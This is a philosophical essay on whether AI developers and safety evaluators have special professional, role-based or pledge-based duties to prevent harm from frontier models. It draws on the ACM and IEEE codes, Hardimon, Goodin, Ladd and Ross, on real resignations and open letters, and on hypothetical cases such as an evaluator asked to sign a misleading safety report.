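Both also require people to report dangers. IEEE members must promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public or the environment. Under the ACM Code (2018), computing professionals must report any signs of system risks that might result in harm, and if their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. They should assess the situation carefully first, because a misguided report can do harm. They must also keep information confidential, except for evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the Code,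 which they may disclose to appropriate authorities. A researcher's evidence that her company was secretly violating its safety policy would seem to fall under this exception.

The ACM Code permits professionals to decline work more than it requires them to. It leaves the final decision on whether to take on a task to the professional's own ethical judgment, although this provision comes at the end of a principle about competence. When misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option according to the Code "may be" not to implement the system. An older version of the IEEE code required members to take on technological tasks only if they were qualified or had fully disclosed their limitations. This gives members a reason to decline work they would do badly, but hardly addresses work that is dangerous even when done well.

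The ACM Code principle most relevant to frontier AI requires developers to take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. Although written in 2018, this principle fits today's models well. But it governs deployment rather than training, and a company could claim to comply by continuing to test a deployed model. A researcher who wanted to show that the Code obliged her to stop training a model would have to rely on its general principle of avoiding harm.

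It is also not obvious that the Code binds her. The ACM writes that it is meant to guide all computing professionals, including students and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", but according to Communications of the ACM, only members must commit to abide by it. The IEEE code likewise opens with "We, the members". A member has therefore agreed to her society's code, and the society can hold her to it and release her from it if she resigns. This is much closer to an ordinary promise than a company's policy is. People who never joined have made no such agreement, and a society cannot bind them by addressing a document to them. They are bound only if Davis's argument about cheating applies to them.

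### Whether AI developers fit the definition

Davis defines an occupation partly by its recognisable body of knowledge, skill and judgment, and people can acquire these by different routes. AI developers may therefore share an occupation even though their backgrounds include computer science, mathematics, physics and several kinds of engineering. Those who train and test large models for a living plausibly have enough knowledge, skill and judgment in common, while the company's lawyers and sales staff do not.

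AI developers' varied training matters more to whether they already belong to an existing profession. An electrical engineer who moves to an AI company is still bound by her profession's standards. A mathematician or physicist on the same team may never have claimed to be an engineer or a computing professional, and Davis thinks the obligation comes from making that claim. A job title such as "research engineer" doesn't settle whether someone belongs to the profession. Byrne reports that Davis doesn't count even software engineers as engineers, partly because their code of ethics departs too far from the engineering codes. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* takes a broader view and gives computer scientists the same core commitment to public welfare as engineers. That view would cover many AI developers, but not the physicist.

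AI developers might instead organise to form a profession of their own. More than a thousand of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", so they can evidently act together across companies, but it is a request to the government, not a set of standards for their own work. Company safety frameworks do contain standards, but employers wrote them and can rewrite them, so they cannot serve as a code meant to protect staff from pressure by those employers.

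Davis's requirement of openness is harder still to meet. A hospital expects the physicians it hires to follow medical ethics, and it hires them partly because of that expectation. An employer who hears that someone is an AI developer learns something about her skills but almost nothing about her standards. If employers expect no special standards, a developer who has none is not enjoying a benefit under false pretences, so it is hard to see whom she is cheating.

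Safe and useful AI could serve as the developers' ideal, since any rational person could welcome it and it is no vaguer than the usefulness of chemists. People dispute whether developers are pursuing it in a morally permissible way. If Jacob Coxon was right to accuse two leading companies of gambling with people's lives, no code could turn that way of working into a profession. The general duty not to endanger others, rather than a professional obligation, would require their developers to stop or change what they were doing.

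Davis's remaining requirement is for standards beyond law, market and ordinary morality. The ACM and IEEE codes contain some, but Davis also requires that people follow them. In AI, good evidence of this would be a team that refused to clear an inadequately tested model, and colleagues elsewhere who refused to clear it in the team's place. Leo Gao comments that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. If that is as true of employees as of companies, it suggests that developers can't yet expect such refusals from one another. By Davis's criteria, then, AI development is at best a "profession-in-the-making", the phrase he and Luegenbiehl use for engineering so long as engineers have not fully agreed on how to pursue their ideal.

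An AI profession would also have to be international, since the companies compete across borders. Didier (2019), in *Engineering and Business Ethics*, argues that the division between professions and other occupations grew out of Anglo-American history and means little in many other places. In France, the more important distinction is between ordinary employees and *cadres*, managers and highly skilled staff with their own employment and pension rights. Davis maintains that engineering is a profession everywhere, whatever the local vocabulary, and he may be right, because his argument requires only that the practice exist. But a practice that existed only in California would give a developer there little protection if her company could move the work to an office where the practice was unknown.

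### The comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives the best-known reasons for doubting that AI developers resemble a profession. By then, companies and public bodies had published at least 84 statements of AI ethics, which had converged on principles much like those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that medicine has four things that make such principles work, and that AI development lacks all of them.

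Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no patient, and their employers, users and the people affected by their systems want different things. Mittelstadt says that companies and their staff owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. One reply is that Davis's engineers also work for companies whose interests can conflict with the public's, and their codes set out what to do when that happens. A code would be much less useful if everyone's interests coincided. This reply shows that a profession can exist without patients, but not that AI developers have agreed on whose interests come first.

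Medicine also has a long history of revising its norms after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed the Nazi experiments on human beings. Mittelstadt finds the ACM and IEEE codes short and theoretical by comparison. But every profession starts without that history. American engineers had no codes of ethics before the twentieth century, and one of their first, adopted in 1912, made protecting the client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation. Engineers only later put the public first. AI developers could make the same change, perhaps faster, but a standard they may adopt in ten years doesn't bind anyone now. They also learn from failure less easily than doctors do, because they may never find out how their decisions affected people.

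The third contrast is in methods. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies for turning principles into decisions, whereas AI developers have to decide for themselves what words like "fairness" and "dignity" require. This is less true of safety than it was in 2019, because several companies have since published if-then commitments. Engineers have built up precedents through a board at the National Society of Professional Engineers that answers members' ethical questions. The board had collected and published about 200 of its opinions by the time Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote. AI developers could set up a similar board now, but it would not give them reliable tests. Anthropic found that its own tests often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

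Finally, a negligent doctor can be sued or lose the right to practise, while a developer can keep working after being expelled from the ACM. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems. Davis would reply that an obligation can exist without a penalty, as with a promise to a friend. American engineering societies generally do not enforce their codes, and most American engineers have no licence, yet Lund still had a professional duty. This seems correct, but it does not answer Mittelstadt's main question of whether principles can guarantee good conduct, since someone who has a duty may still ignore it.

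Mittelstadt's contrasts count against the claim that AI developers are now a profession in Davis's sense, because a shared aim and settled norms are a large part of a living practice. The contrasts do not show that AI developers could never become one.

### Whether a code changes decisions

In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the ACM Code influences people's choices. They gave software professionals and students short descriptions of ethical decisions that come up at work. Mittelstadt reports that the Code had little effect on what they chose. He also cites a meta-analysis of studies on codes in other fields, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them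 into their culture and actively enforced them.

These results suggest that circulating a document is unlikely to make AI safer, but they are weaker evidence about obligation. Drivers who ignore a poster about speeding still have a duty not to speed. Davis cannot rely entirely on this reply, because he admits that a code nobody follows creates no professional duty. But an experiment in which the Code makes no difference does not show that nobody follows it. People who already do what a code requires will give the same answers with or without it, and so will people who don't care. To tell these groups apart, researchers would have to know how good the answers were, as well as whether they changed.

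Vignettes are also poorly suited to testing what Davis thinks codes are for. Lund knew the right answer when he was thinking as an engineer, and he gave it until his boss pressured him. A better experiment would test whether managers back down when an employee cites a professional standard, and whether the next person they ask also refuses.

Davis and his colleagues studied ten Chicago-area firms that employed engineers. According to Byrne, they found that the engineers were not conscious of codes of ethics but did stress safety and quality. This is consistent with the theory, since Luegenbiehl and Davis say that engineers can act as their code requires without knowing it exists. If AI developers came to insist on safety in the same way, and to back one another when they did, they could have a professional standard even if hardly any of them had read it.

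## The view that safety roles carry duties of their own

A hotel lifeguard need not belong to a profession, and she may never have promised the swimmers anything, since her contract is with the hotel. Yet if she falls asleep on duty and a child drowns, she seems to have failed the child as well as her employer. People who think that safety roles carry duties of their own see AI evaluators in much the same way. They think that by taking a job meant to find a model's dangers, an evaluator comes to owe something to the people those dangers threaten, even if she never signed a pledge or joined a society with a code.

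### How a job could create a moral duty

Michael Hardimon, in "Role Obligations" (1994), describes a role as a set of rights and duties that an institution attaches to a position to serve some function. A role obligation is a moral requirement that gets its content from that function and its force from the role. A person acquires the obligations of a job by accepting it, and she accepts them all together. A new judge does not agree separately to hear both sides. Likewise, an evaluator who has accepted the job can't say she agreed to run the tests but not to report bad results.

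Hardimon thinks a role binds the person in it only if she would accept it on reflection, after stepping back and asking whether anybody ought to occupy it. He devised this condition mainly for roles that people don't choose, such as daughter or citizen, but it extends naturally to jobs. An evaluator can probably endorse her role if her results sometimes delay a release, but probably not if the company keeps her team only for show. This is awkward, because she would then have no role obligations in just the kind of company where the public most needs someone to take the job seriously.

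Robert Goodin avoids this difficulty in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argues that a person has a special responsibility to protect anyone whose interests are vulnerable to her choices, and that the responsibility is heavier the more her choices can affect those interests. He thinks the same principle explains most of the duties that people usually trace to promises, contracts and family ties. On his account, an evaluator owes the public care whether or not she endorses her role, because a careless test could let a dangerous model through and few people outside the company could catch the mistake.

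Goodin's principle may cover too many people. Outsiders are at least as vulnerable to the choices of a capabilities researcher, whose job is to make models more capable, as to those of a safety evaluator. If vulnerability is all that counts, both have demanding duties and the evaluator's safety role adds nothing. A defender of role duties therefore has to find some feature of the safety role that the capabilities researcher's role lacks.

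### Responsibility for checking

The most obvious difference is that the company has made the evaluator responsible for checking its models. In "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988), Goodin argues that many special duties are general duties that a community has assigned to particular people so that someone performs them. When a swimmer gets into trouble off a crowded beach, everyone has some reason to help, but each may wait for the others, or they may all plunge in and get in one another's way. Appointing a lifeguard solves both problems. Similarly, everyone at an AI company has reason to want a new model tested, and the evaluator has the duty to test it.

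An evaluator has a duty to look for hidden dangers. The researcher at the next desk does not, though he must not ignore an obvious one. Suppose a model can write working malware, and neither of them knows it because the evaluator skipped the test. She has been negligent, while he is probably blameless. This difference did not appear in the earlier comparison of the researcher and the contractor because those two already knew the same things.

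Companies can reassign this responsibility. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports that OpenAI has shifted some safety work from separate teams to the researchers and engineers who build its models. These employees may spot problems earlier, but the company may lose an independent check on people who want a more capable model sooner. A capabilities researcher who takes on part of this work also takes on the duty to look for problems, whatever his job title.

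### What insiders know

Safety staff also know things that outsiders don't. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024, is the classic statement of why this matters. Its thirteen signatories were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar. Six signed anonymously, including four of the five current employees.

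The signatories argue that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are. They say the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share this information with governments. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, past and present insiders are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Less than two weeks earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The signatories evidently did not think such promises removed the need for insiders to speak out.

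The letter claims a right to warn, though, not a duty. Goodin's principle could support a duty, since people who depend on a few insiders for a warning are vulnerable to their silence. But that duty would fall on any insider who knew enough, and the researcher who trained a model may know more about its abilities than the evaluator does. It would also fall on former employees, whom the letter expressly includes, because they keep their knowledge when they leave. If they still have a duty to warn, it comes from what they know rather than from the job in which they learned it.

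The signatories asked companies to accept four principles, with mixed success. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to stop threatening people's vested benefits over such criticism. OpenAI had required departing staff to accept such terms or lose their equity. This became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign. In May 2024, shortly before the letter appeared, OpenAI told former employees that it would release them from those terms.

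They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. OpenAI told Computer Weekly that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. Both channels are internal, so they meet only part of the request.

The third principle was a culture of open criticism. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. That is a good sign, but senior executives at several companies signed it too, so it is a weak test of whether staff can safely criticise their own employer.

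Finally, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. California now gives some legal protection to employees whose jobs involve managing the most serious risks. But OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, covered in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), shows that the line between a warning and a leak is still disputed.

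### Who relies on the evaluator

Once a lifeguard arrives, the other bathers stop watching the water. Similarly, a capabilities researcher at an AI company can concentrate on making the model better because he assumes that somebody else will test it before release. If the evaluator quietly stops testing, people may be worse off than if she had never taken the job, because others might otherwise have checked the model themselves. Her presence encouraged everyone else to rely on her, so she has done more than withhold a benefit.

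Outsiders rely on the evaluator less directly. Most will never learn her name, and readers of a safety report cannot repeat her tests. It is also doubtful how far the public can reasonably rely on companies that have dropped earlier promises. But people can depend on the evaluator without relying on her. A sceptic who disbelieves every safety report will still suffer from whatever she misses. He can claim little on Scanlon's account of promising, because he expects little, but Goodin's principle protects him as well as people who trust the reports.

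Reliance distinguishes the safety evaluator's role from the capabilities researcher's better than knowledge does. Other people stop checking for dangers because the evaluator is there. They depend on the researcher too, since his mistakes can hurt them, but they don't stop checking because of him. He does owe the evaluator honesty. If he hides a worrying result from her, he undermines the check everyone else relies on, and he can't excuse himself by saying that safety was her job.

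### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports, known as system cards, that OpenAI published with its major launches. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the policy for managing severe risks, and had overseen the reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes Robinson, who was neither a programmer nor a data scientist, as a conduit between the people building the models and the public. That is close to the kind of role the argument from reliance concerns.

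Robinson's essay is mainly about what the company's work required, and only indirectly about his own obligations. He wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (quoted in Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). He objected to its practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards as problems emerged. He thought laboratories should instead copy the nuclear and aviation industries, which rely on "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). He also wanted new science to ensure that more capable models would make safe choices when nobody was watching.

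In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson explained redundancy with the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Other safeguards catch the mistake before it becomes a disaster. He said AI companies don't yet have that kind of infrastructure. If he is right, outsiders are more vulnerable to each checker at an AI company than airline passengers are to each mechanic, and on Goodin's principle each checker has a heavier responsibility. More layers of checking would reduce the dependence on any one person, but only if each person checked as carefully as if nobody came after them, since a second mechanic who simply trusts the first adds no protection.

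According to Infobae, Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept training and deploying dangerous models while publishing warnings about them. Robinson's complaint is about how the company responded to the warnings, not whether they were accurate. If a report writer's only duty were to inform the public, accurate warnings would have fulfilled it. Robinson evidently thought that safety work was also supposed to make the company more careful. That is a reasonable view of the work's purpose but a poor measure of one person's duty, because a report writer can control what a report says but not whether the company trains its next model.

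According to The Indian Express, OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

Accounts of the essay differ on whether Robinson thought he should have done more. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports him saying that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, which suggests that he failed in a duty. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, drawing on Business Insider, reports him saying only that he could have, which implies a choice but not a duty. Both say that the pace of work left hardly any time to change the company from within, and that he decided to press for change from outside.

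On Hardimon's view, he was free to resign, and the job's obligations passed to whoever took it over. On Goodin's view, it matters whether the people who had depended on him were better protected after he left, which depends partly on his successor. Resigning may well have been the right choice, but neither view implies that a colleague in the same role failed in a duty by staying to write the next report.

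### An evaluator with a report to sign

Suppose Nadia evaluates models at a company that requires an evaluator's signature on the safety report before each release. The draft says that her team found no clear evidence that the new model could help a novice break into a hospital's computers. This is true, but the team got only three of its ten planned days of testing, and the draft leaves out two worrying results because they were inconclusive. Most readers would think that the team had tested thoroughly and found nothing. Her manager wants her signature by Friday. Nadia has told all this to Owen, who trained the model.

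| What Nadia owes | To whom | Whether she would owe it in Owen's job |
|---|---|---|
| To tell her manager why the draft misleads and how to correct it | Her employer | Only in a weaker form: Owen should pass on a serious worry |
| To keep trade secrets that have no bearing on the danger | Her employer | Yes |
| To test competently and press for the missing seven days | Her employer and the public | No |
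| To tell the people preparing the release that she has not cleared the model | Her colleagues | No, because nobody is waiting for Owen's clearance |
| To refuse to sign a misleading report | Her colleagues and the public | Yes, if someone asked Owen to sign |
| To correct a misleading report that has already gone out under her name | Her colleagues and the public | No, unless Owen had helped to write it |

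Nadia's refusal to sign doesn't depend on her role, though it is the most dramatic item. Anyone has a duty not to deceive people about a danger, and she faces the question because her job puts the report in front of her. She doesn't owe the company a signature, though her manager might say she does because it pays her to sign reports. The company asked for a check, and her signature wouldn't be a check if she would give it whatever the tests showed.

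Her role gives her three duties that she would not have in Owen's job. She has to look for the danger, tell the people waiting for her answer, and correct what she has already told them. None of these requires her to block the release. If her manager finds somebody else to sign, she may have done everything her role demands once she has refused and explained why to the people relying on her. Whether she must then warn outsiders depends on how serious the danger is and whether a warning would help. Owen faces almost the same question, because he knows what she knows.

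### Whether an employer can rewrite the duty

Suppose the company changes Nadia's job so that evaluators "advise on" safety reports and a product manager signs them. A. John Simmons's work suggests that this change may end her special duties. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he argues that the duties an institution attaches to a position are morally binding only if something independent of the institution supports them, such as a promise. He pressed a similar point against Hardimon in "External Justifications and Institutional Roles" (1996). For example, a tobacco company could create a post whose holder must cast doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and nobody who took that post would be morally obliged to do it well.

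If Nadia's duties rest on her agreement with her employer, her employer can release her from them, and it has just done so. The worry is realistic. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems, after both leaders left in 2024, and it disbanded its Mission Alignment team in 2026, according to Tom's Guide. Hardimon could reply that a role's function limits how far anyone may redefine it, so that a hospital, for example, can't change what a surgeon owes her patients by sending a memo. But surgeons have standards that no single hospital controls. AI evaluators mostly lack such standards, so their employers have much more freedom to define the evaluator's function.

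A better reply starts from Simmons's own premise that an employer cannot create a moral duty just by writing it into a job description. By the same reasoning, an employer cannot abolish a duty just by crossing it out. The duty lasts as long as its independent support does. If the hotel sends its lifeguard to work behind the bar at noon, while people are still swimming beside a sign that promises a lifeguard on duty, she must at least call them out of the water or find someone to take over. The hotel can't excuse her from that, because the swimmers are the ones who might drown.

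Nadia is in a similar position on Monday. Some colleagues may believe that she still clears each model, and customers may be using an older one in reliance on a report she signed. She has a duty to tell them that she has stopped checking, and if she learns that the old report was wrong, she should try to get it corrected. Her employer can change her future work, but it can't waive other people's claim not to be misled by what she has already done.

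This duty has limits. The lifeguard does nothing wrong by leaving once the swimmers know that nobody is watching, and Nadia doesn't have to keep testing models once the company has told everyone that evaluators no longer clear them. But swimmers who hear the warning can get out of the pool, while most people whom an advanced AI system might harm have no comparable way to protect themselves. Once warned, they no longer rely on Nadia, but they are still as vulnerable to her as before, and just as vulnerable to Owen.

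## The view that there are no special obligations, only general ones

Nadia and Owen both know that the safety report is misleading. If the danger is serious enough, both must stop working on the model. A sceptic about special obligations thinks the danger also explains nearly everything else Nadia should do. On this view, AI developers have the same duties about safety as everyone else, and they must do more only because they know more and could do more harm. The sceptic thinks that talk of pledges and professions adds nothing and may mislead people about who has to act.

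William Godwin defended an extreme version of this view in *Political Justice* (1793). He argued that a person should do what she promised only if it is right, and then because it is right, not because she promised. If he agrees to meet a ship's captain at the Royal Exchange in London, and the captain drops his other business to come, Godwin thinks he should go only because the captain would otherwise waste his time. He would have just as much reason to go if he had learned from someone else that the captain would be there. OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, remarks that since a debt is a kind of promise, Godwin's creditors would not have liked this theory.

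Few philosophers now hold that there are no special obligations. A sceptic about AI developers' special obligations needs only the weaker claim that developers' pledges, codes and job titles never change what they should do about a danger.

### Ladd's case against codes

In "The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics: An Intellectual and Moral Confusion" (1980), the philosopher John Ladd argues that people who write professional codes of ethics confuse ethics with lawmaking. A parliament can set a speed limit by vote, but a vote can't settle whether a lie is wrong, because anyone may still ask whether the vote was right. For Ladd, ethics consists of deliberation and argument, which each person must carry out for herself. According to the teaching summary in Open Textbooks' *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics* (2015), he adds that a society that attaches penalties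 to its ethical principles turns them into something like laws, which its members obey from fear of punishment rather than respect for what is right.

Ladd also denies that professionals have a morality of their own. He writes that they are not "exempt from the common obligations, duties and responsibilities that are binding on ordinary people". He criticizes, for example, the lawyer who says that an adversarial legal system entitles him to lie. The counterpart in an AI company would be an engineer who says that his confidentiality agreement entitles him to hide a serious danger from the people it threatens.

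This argument is convincing about excuses, but people who believe in special obligations for AI developers mostly want to add duties, not grant exemptions. They think Nadia, as an evaluator, has to look for dangers that Owen may leave to her, not that her job permits her to lie. She could have that duty even if Ladd is right that no profession has a separate morality.

Ladd's argument about codes also proves less than it seems to. A driver cannot work out by moral reflection alone whether to keep left or right, but once a country has chosen a side, driving on the other is wrong because it could kill someone. The country's convention changed what an ordinary duty requires, without anyone voting on a moral truth. Davis can say the same of the engineers' code. Ladd's point about thinking for oneself has even less force against a personal pledge, because the person who makes the pledge imposes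 it on herself.

He is right that a code can make a bad rule look respectable. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding, a rule that served engineers' own interests, until the US Supreme Court found that it violated antitrust law. Willard (1985), in *How to Make 'Professional Ethics' Ethics*, gives a smaller example. More than 100 Los Angeles restaurants pledged to hold down their prices during the 1984 Olympics, and the chairman of their ethics committee said its purpose was "first and foremost" to improve the image of the city and its restaurants. Willard concluded that the committee had nothing essential to do with ethics. AI companies' pledges may deserve the same suspicion. Still, a diner who chose a restaurant because of the pledge and then found that it had doubled its prices would have a fair complaint, whatever the owner's motive for signing.

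### Goldman's test for roles

Some roles do seem to change what is right. A judge, for example, may have to impose a sentence she considers too harsh. Von Eschenbach (2023) asks how ordinary morality, if it is the basis of professional norms, can justify its own violation.

The philosopher Alan Goldman proposed an answer in a 1980 book on the moral foundations of professional ethics. He calls a role "strongly differentiated" if the person in it must give some norm more weight than it would have elsewhere. Willard quotes Goldman's conditions. The role must serve a vital social function, and the institution must be unable to achieve some central value unless people in the role give the norm this extra weight. Achieving that value must also justify whatever is morally lost in the process. In other words, a role changes what is right only if the people in it do better overall by following its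 rules than by judging each case directly.

Judges pass the test, presumably because nobody could predict the decisions of courts whose judges each followed their own conscience. Goldman thinks prosecutors and police pass too, but lawyers in general, doctors and business managers do not. His conclusion about managers matters most for AI companies. A chief executive who releases a risky model can't defend himself by saying it was his job to make a profit. He could argue that a more careless company would otherwise have taken the lead, but anyone could make that argument, and it needs evidence.

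A safety role might do better. Suppose evaluators follow a rule never to clear a model before finishing every planned test. Nadia, an evaluator, feels sure after three of the ten planned days that a model is harmless, and she is right. The rule still makes her delay the release. But evaluators facing a deadline will sometimes feel sure when they shouldn't, and if their mistakes would do more harm than the delays, the rule passes Goldman's test. Karnofsky's account of the pressure he felt to find that models fell short of a threshold suggests that people in AI companies do not always judge under ideal conditions. But that pressure came from a rule with ruinous consequences, so his experience also counts against making rules too drastic.

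Richardson (2002), reviewing Goldman's later book *Practical Rules*, asks who is supposed to need rules, philosophers who want to state what makes acts right or ordinary people who want to reason well. A sceptic can say that the evaluators' rule only helps Nadia reason well about her general duty not to endanger people. But she should follow the rule even when she is right and it protects nobody, and Owen has no such rule. Her duty to follow it is therefore hard to distinguish from a role obligation.

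### Two arguments for leaving capabilities work

Sceptics can also point out that people alarmed about AI often argue without mentioning promises. *Stop pushing the bus*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, compares capabilities researchers to people who push a bus full of children toward a cliff and earn money for every step. None of them could defend himself by saying that if he stopped, the others would get all the money. The post concludes that researchers should refuse to work on capabilities until safety has caught up.

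*Do you work at an AI lab?* more bluntly urges employees of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies to quit at once, and warns that their consciences will not forgive them if they stay. The discussion includes a ready-made resignation letter and a prediction that people who leave will soon look like early heroes, as Geoffrey Hinton did after he left Google in 2023.

Neither post asks what anyone has signed. They share an argument with three premises:

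1. Capabilities work helps to create a grave danger while safety lags behind.
2. Nobody may help to create a grave danger to others for pay.
3. It is no excuse that somebody else would do the work instead.

Hardly anyone would reject the second premise, which is close to the general duty not to expose others to serious unjustified risk. The other two premises are more doubtful.

One commenter on the bus post objects to the first premise because a bus pushed toward a precipice is certain to go over, while nobody has proved that AI is certain to end in disaster. Another considers a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at about 10% and whom the company could easily replace. This commenter would applaud her altruism if she stopped work, which suggests that she isn't obliged to stop. Someone replies that pushing children toward a 10% chance of a precipice is "also pretty harsh". That seems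 right for a researcher who accepts the figure, but many do not. The quitting post accuses such people of deceiving themselves, and a commenter points out that Christians and atheists could accuse each other of the same thing. A researcher who has avoided looking at the evidence may be at fault, but one who has studied it and honestly thinks the risk is tiny isn't knowingly endangering anyone.

The third premise depends on which general duty is at stake. A getaway driver can't excuse himself by saying that the gang had another driver, because he has a duty not to take part in a robbery. But if a researcher's duty is to reduce the danger, it matters who replaces her. One commenter on the quitting post shares its writer's fear and puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50%, but thinks concerned researchers should probably stay, because their replacements would care less and the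 staff might later be able to press for a pause.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to people who take jobs at leading AI companies hoping to do good there. An engineer who says "better me than someone else" assumes that she won't advance capabilities more than the other candidate would, that she will make the models safer, and that she couldn't do more good elsewhere, such as in policy. Someone who plans to blow the whistle may be too junior to learn the important secrets. She will probably get only one chance to use what she knows, and outsiders may not recognise her evidence as alarming. These are good reasons to distrust a convenient excuse, but they concern likely effects, which may differ between a new recruit and someone who already runs a team.

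The post also questions safety roles, on the grounds that most safety work at these companies enables or excuses building ever larger models. If that is true, Nadia could do everything her role requires and still make matters worse.

*Stop pushing the bus* also claims that researchers need not wait for one another, since everyone's children will die if the bus goes over. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic, commenting on the LessWrong post *Safety researchers should take public stance*, sees it differently. The researcher considers any speeding up of AI a drawback, but thinks the work is probably good on balance because it is valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence. The researcher would probably quit if large numbers of people at other companies felt the same way.

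A conditional pledge might give such a person the missing assurance, and the bus post comes close to proposing one. It describes an imaginary plaque on a researcher's desk, stating that the researcher won't do capabilities work while safety lags behind. The same wording sets out when to return to work and when to stop again. The post's argument for stopping appeals only to the danger, but anyone who put up the plaque would be making a public pledge.

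### When a pledge changes what someone should do

Comparing the researcher with the contractor tests whether the pledge is redundant. If both should act the same way, the pledge adds nothing. The result depends heavily on the example.

Suppose Karl has made no safety pledge and is about to start a training run that, on evidence everyone accepts, will probably give criminals the means to shut down hospitals. He must refuse, just as he would have to if he had pledged to refuse such work. The pledge might give him a further reason, and breaking it might wrong a further person, but a sceptic can always say that the danger was enough to require him to refuse.

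Suppose Karl has promised a colleague not to work on any model with an incomplete test report, and the only missing result concerns how well the model rhymes in Welsh, so the risk is trivial. Most people would think he may carry on, since the promise was surely about tests that matter. If the colleague insists and Karl ought to go along with him, the promise has created a duty, but of the same sort as if he had promised to wear a green tie on Fridays. The sceptic can accept that promises bind people in this way and still deny that they add anything to what developers owe others where danger is concerned.

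The useful case has a moderate, disputed risk and a clear pledge. Lena and Karl do the same work on a new model. Informed people disagree about whether the next training run is safe enough, and a conscientious person could either start now or wait a month. Lena and her colleague Sam have promised each other not to work on the run until outside evaluators report on the previous model. The evaluators haven't reported yet, and Sam has told his manager that he won't start. Karl may start work because he made no promise, but Lena may not unless Sam releases her or something much more important comes up. Without her promise, she would be as free to start as Karl, although the danger would be the same.

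A little algebra shows why the risk has to be moderate. Let *c* be the strength of the reasons to carry on, *r* the strength of the reasons to stop that come from the danger, and *p* the weight of the pledge. Suppose for simplicity that the weights can be added. Without a pledge, a person must stop if *r* > *c*. With one, she must stop if *r* + *p* > *c*. The pledge therefore changes the answer only when

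*r* ≤ *c* < *r* + *p*.

When the risk is grave, *r* exceeds *c*, so the pledge is not needed. When the risk is trivial, *r* is close to zero, so the pledge has to outweigh *c* almost by itself. A pledge can turn a serious but inconclusive reason to protect people into a duty to stop only when the risk is moderate.

Godwin would say that Lena should stop because Sam will suffer if she doesn't, and that her promise is irrelevant. Ross (1930) gives the classic reply in *The Right and the Good*. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would do him 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do somebody else 1,001 units, and that the other consequences are equally good. Ross thinks the extra unit would not justify breaking the promise. Since the consequences already include the disappointment and any loss of trust, the promise itself must be a reason to keep it.

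Ross thinks that theories like Godwin's overlook the "highly personal character of duty". Lena's case supports him, because she couldn't free herself to start work just by warning Sam in time. Sam is someone she could help or harm, but he is also the person she gave her word to.

Ross doesn't think promises always override other duties. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the appointment to prevent a serious accident, although she should feel some compunction and make it up to the friend. Similarly, if the training run would fix a dangerous fault in a model that hospitals already use, Lena should probably start work and apologise to Sam.

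Everyone ought to keep their promises, so the sceptic might finally object that Lena's duty to wait is only a general one. But her duty depends on something she did, and Karl doesn't share it, which is all that "special obligation" means. A better objection is that few pledges in AI are like Lena's. "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't specify a work task to refuse, a condition for refusing it or a person who could release someone from the pledge.

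### Who else is responsible

Someone who accepts Lena's case might still worry that special obligations give everyone else an excuse. If safety is the evaluators' job, other researchers may stop thinking about it. Pledges can make this worse, because the most scrupulous people are the most likely to make them. Lena may lose her job, while Karl keeps his and can tell himself that he never broke a promise. An ambitious recruit might then decide not to make any pledges.

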